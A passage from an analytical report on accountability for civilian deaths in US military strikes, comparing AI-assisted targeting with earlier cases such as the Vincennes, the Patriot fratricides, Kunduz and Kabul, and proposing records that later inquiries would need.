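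The military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally, and in January 2025 it sent his family a letter of condolence. The letter did not explain how he had died. His brother says the family received no compensation from the United States. (One source had listed al-Rawi among a militia's dead, but most sources told Airwars that he belonged to no armed group.)

Shabibi and Croft investigated the case for Airwars and The Independent, and asked whether AI had caused the mistake. In Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a military spokesperson said there was "no indication" that anyone had used AI at any point in the targeting process. The spokesperson also said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those Moore had described.

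Both answers could be true, though they seem to contradict each other. If nobody recorded which targets the software had suggested, an investigator would find no indication of AI whether or not it had been used, so the first answer would not be evidence that people chose the target unaided. Airwars, which has read hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm, says none examined the technology used in choosing the target.

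Without this record, an inquiry cannot tell whether software proposed a target, so it cannot ask whether reviewers checked the proposal or only ratified it. It cannot hold anyone responsible for the software's threshold, because there may not have been one. A prosecutor cannot show that an officer ignored a warning without knowing what was on the screen. The engineers do not learn of the mistake, so they cannot correct it, and the victims' families cannot get an explanation.

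Without a record of which strikes the software recommended, the force also cannot calculate the software's error rate. Suppose it carries out 1,000 strikes, 500 of them on the software's recommendation, and ten kill civilians by mistake. The software could have recommended none of those ten or all of them, so its error rate could be anything from 0 to 2 per cent. The force therefore cannot tell whether the software makes strikes safer or more dangerous.

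### The Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

Two older inquiries had much better records to work from and reached opposite conclusions about trust in machines. On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system had recorded a civilian transponder code and a steady climb. But crew members reported an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them, and the captain, with only a few minutes to decide, fired.

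Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US military's investigation, concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had made the crew unconsciously distort the data. The equipment also made the mistake easier to make. The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude, so he depended on people calling it out. One operator had also picked up a military transponder code, which probably came from another aircraft at the airport that Flight 655 had just left. The captain of a nearby American frigate, USS Sides, had been tracking Flight 655 and thought it was no threat, but his judgement did not affect the decision.

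Several of the sailors told Fogarty that the aircraft had been descending. They seem to have been sincere, and without the Aegis tapes their testimony would have been the main evidence. Fogarty recommended a letter of censure for the officer coordinating the ship's air defence, but Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci rejected it. The captain later received a medal for his time in command.

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They believed the classification and fired, killing both airmen. Ten days later, Patriot missiles shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system misclassified it as a ballistic missile.

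A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot system's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were very broad, because they covered missiles from all over the world and not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado's identification equipment was probably not working. The Patriot crew had trained to recognise general threats but not to spot false alarms, and their battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so they could not easily check with anyone who had a wider view. No inquiry is publicly known to have led to the operators being punished.

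The Pentagon's Defense Science Board later estimated there had been about 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile attack. At that ratio, if a system caught every missile and mistook one friendly aircraft in 10,000 for a missile, about 29 per cent of its alarms would be false. The Patriot crews needed to know this before the war, because nobody can work it out in the minute before a missile seems about to arrive.

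An organiser who studied only the Vincennes might teach reviewers to trust the machine more, which would have made the Patriot accident more likely. Studying only the Patriot might lead to the opposite mistake. Both crews had too little time and no easy way to check their beliefs against an independent source, and a panel's procedures can correct those faults whether its members tend to trust the machine too much or too little.

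### Kunduz and Kabul

American forces have also attacked the wrong people without any recommendation from AI. On 3 October 2015 an AC-130 gunship fired for about half an hour on a Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. MSF counted 42 dead. The crew were looking for an intelligence headquarters about 400 metres away, which the Taliban had seized.

The hospital was on the military's no-strike list, and MSF had sent its coordinates to the American forces, but the crew had taken off in a hurry without the list. When they entered the coordinates of the headquarters, the aircraft's targeting system pointed at an empty field, so they looked for a nearby building that fitted a verbal description and settled on the hospital. When the aircraft later moved closer, the system pointed to the correct building, but the crew stayed with the hospital. The earlier error had given them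 good reason to doubt the system, which made it easier to ignore when it was right.

The military's inquiry concluded that some of the personnel involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of war. It did not call the attack a war crime, because the personnel had not known the building was a hospital. The military disciplined 16 people, including a general. The penalties included removal from command, letters of reprimand, counselling and retraining, and nobody faced a criminal trial.

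On 29 August 2021, during the withdrawal from Kabul, a drone strike killed ten civilians, including seven children and Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation. Analysts had followed his white Toyota for about eight hours and come to believe he was preparing a bomb attack. The containers they took for explosives probably held water.

Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the strike and blamed mistakes in execution, poor communication and *confirmation bias*, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. He found no violation of the law. Video showed a child at the house two minutes before the launch, though Said thought a viewer could easily miss the child. According to Airwars, a separate military investigation found that trees and a courtyard roof had limited the camera's view. In December 2021 Defense Secretary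 Lloyd Austin accepted his commanders' advice not to punish anyone.

Similar mistakes continued after Kabul. In 2023 American targeters killed a civilian in Syria whom they had mistaken for a senior al-Qaeda leader (Nieberg, 2024, *Civilian killed in 2023 US strike on Al Qaeda leader in Syria*).

### Punishment with and without machines

| Strike | Deaths | What went wrong | Known penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
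| Vincennes, 1988 | 290 | Crew misread or rejected correct data | None |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | 2 | Crew trusted a wrong classification | None |
| Kunduz, 2015 | 42 | Crew chose the wrong building | 16 people disciplined, none prosecuted |
| Kabul, 2021 | 10 | Analysts mistook an aid worker for a bomber | None |
| Al-Qaim, 2024 | At least 1 civilian | Strike killed a bystander; AI's role unknown | None announced |
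| Minab, 2026 | More than 150 | Outdated classification; reported over-reliance on AI | None announced |

Nobody was punished after the Kabul strike, in which people made every important judgement, so the lack of punishment after Minab doesn't by itself show that AI is to blame. Most of the gap in punishment existed before machines recommended targets. These six cases were chosen because they are well known, so they can't show how often people escape punishment, but they do show that removing AI from targeting would not by itself restore accountability.

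The penalties did not rise with the number of deaths. The Vincennes killed about seven times as many people as the gunship in Kunduz, and its crew went unpunished. In Kunduz, unlike in Kabul, investigators found people who had broken specific rules. Publicity and the standing of MSF may also have contributed to the penalties in Kunduz, since governments and journalists around the world were demanding an answer. Still, the comparison supports the earlier argument for a written order requiring panel members to open the original image before voting.

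Machines can widen the gap in other ways, by shortening reviews and giving reviewers something new to rely on. Inquiries must also establish what the software recommended, which nobody had to do for the Kabul strike. In al-Rawi's case, the military could not say. So far, AI has most clearly harmed accountability by making strikes harder to explain.

### The inspector general's review

After the Kabul strike, the Pentagon adopted a Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, with 11 objectives and 133 actions due by the end of September 2025. The DoD Inspector General (2026) reported in May that the department had not fully met any of the 11 objectives. Most were largely complete by February 2025, but then two senior officials proposed cutting or ending much of the programme. Hegseth had not announced a decision by April 2026, but commands lost or reassigned staff, the steering committee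 stopped meeting and the Army ended funding for a shared database of civilian harm.

Several of the failures concern the problems described above. The Army restarted a school that trained red teams but later stopped funding its instructors. The Joint Staff had not standardised how certain an intelligence assessment must be before a commander can treat a target as positively identified. It also had no minimum standards for assessing civilian harm, such as a list of questions that every assessment must answer. Such a list could have required investigators of al-Rawi's death to ask whether software had helped choose the target.

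The department disputed some of the inspector general's findings. The under secretary for policy rejected the need for a plan to ensure compliance with the law, saying that the department already complied, and the Joint Staff said it did track progress. The inspector general replied that the Joint Staff had supplied no new evidence, and left both recommendations unresolved. The inspector general wrote only that the department "may not comply" with its policy on civilian harm, which federal law requires. Just Security says that the department is violating both the policy and the law.

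The inspector general's staff finished their work in September 2025, before the war with Iran, so the review does not cover the cause of the strike on Minab. On the day it came out, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said the United States had no means of corroborating reports of strikes on hospitals and schools, according to The Intercept (2026). The abandoned database could have helped corroborate such reports, but users who tested it had found it unusable. A former Pentagon official who had led harm assessments called the review a "whitewash" that played down how much of the programme had gone. Central Command says it is working to improve civilian protection, and it held a symposium on the subject in October.

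### What a later inquiry would need

An inquiry has to be able to follow one target from the first proposal to the last casualty report, which requires more than the votes, reasons and file-opening times recommended earlier.

| Record | Question it would settle | Case that shows the need |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what first proposed the target, with the software's version and settings | Was there a machine recommendation to review? | Al-Rawi |
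| Every source and its date, including contrary notes in other systems | Did the force already hold the correct information? | Minab |
| A copy of what each reviewer's screen showed at the time | Could a careful person have noticed the mistake? | Minab |
| Original sensor data and radio messages | Do people's memories match what happened? | Vincennes |
| The time of each launch, each warning and the last chance to cancel | Could anyone have stopped the strike? | Kunduz |

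In Kunduz, MSF staff phoned American officers during the attack, but the gunship went on firing. Fox News published a report of two strikes in Minab about 40 minutes apart. If that interval is right, someone might have had time to call off the second. But Stewart and Ali's *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* quotes a munitions specialist who thought the school and the neighbouring compound had been hit simultaneously or nearly so. Launch records would probably settle the timing quickly.

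The simplest way to connect these records is to give each target a permanent number. If al-Rawi's family had reported his death, an investigator could have used the number to find the strike, the file and any software recommendation. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs the Maven algorithms, already puts a standard notice on intelligence products made with AI, according to Airwars. The notice helps an inquiry only if someone copies it into the strike file.

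Software can record most of this automatically. At two minutes of staff time per file, the 13,000 targets that the United States hit in the first weeks of the Iran war would have taken about 433 hours, which is little time for a force of that size. Secrecy is a more serious obstacle, because the records would reveal sources and methods to anyone who obtained them. Someone outside the command could keep a sealed copy for an inquiry, which would also stop a unit from altering a file after a strike went wrong.

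Complaints alone will not reveal every strike that needs an inquiry. Airwars found declassified cases in which officials looked at better images only after someone alleged civilian harm, and then saw that there were no weapons where they thought militants had been holding them. If nobody had complained, those strikes would have stayed on file as successes. The blind second review described earlier should therefore include strikes that seem to have gone well.

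An inquiry also needs a rule for missing records, since otherwise a unit could be held responsible for less because it recorded less. The inquiry could presume that a check did not take place if the unit has no record of it, and let the unit rebut this with other evidence, such as messages sent at the time or proof that the fighting destroyed the file. The presumption should apply to the force and to the officers responsible for keeping records. It would be unfair to apply it to a panel member like Ruth, who may have made every check and had no control over whether the software saved it.
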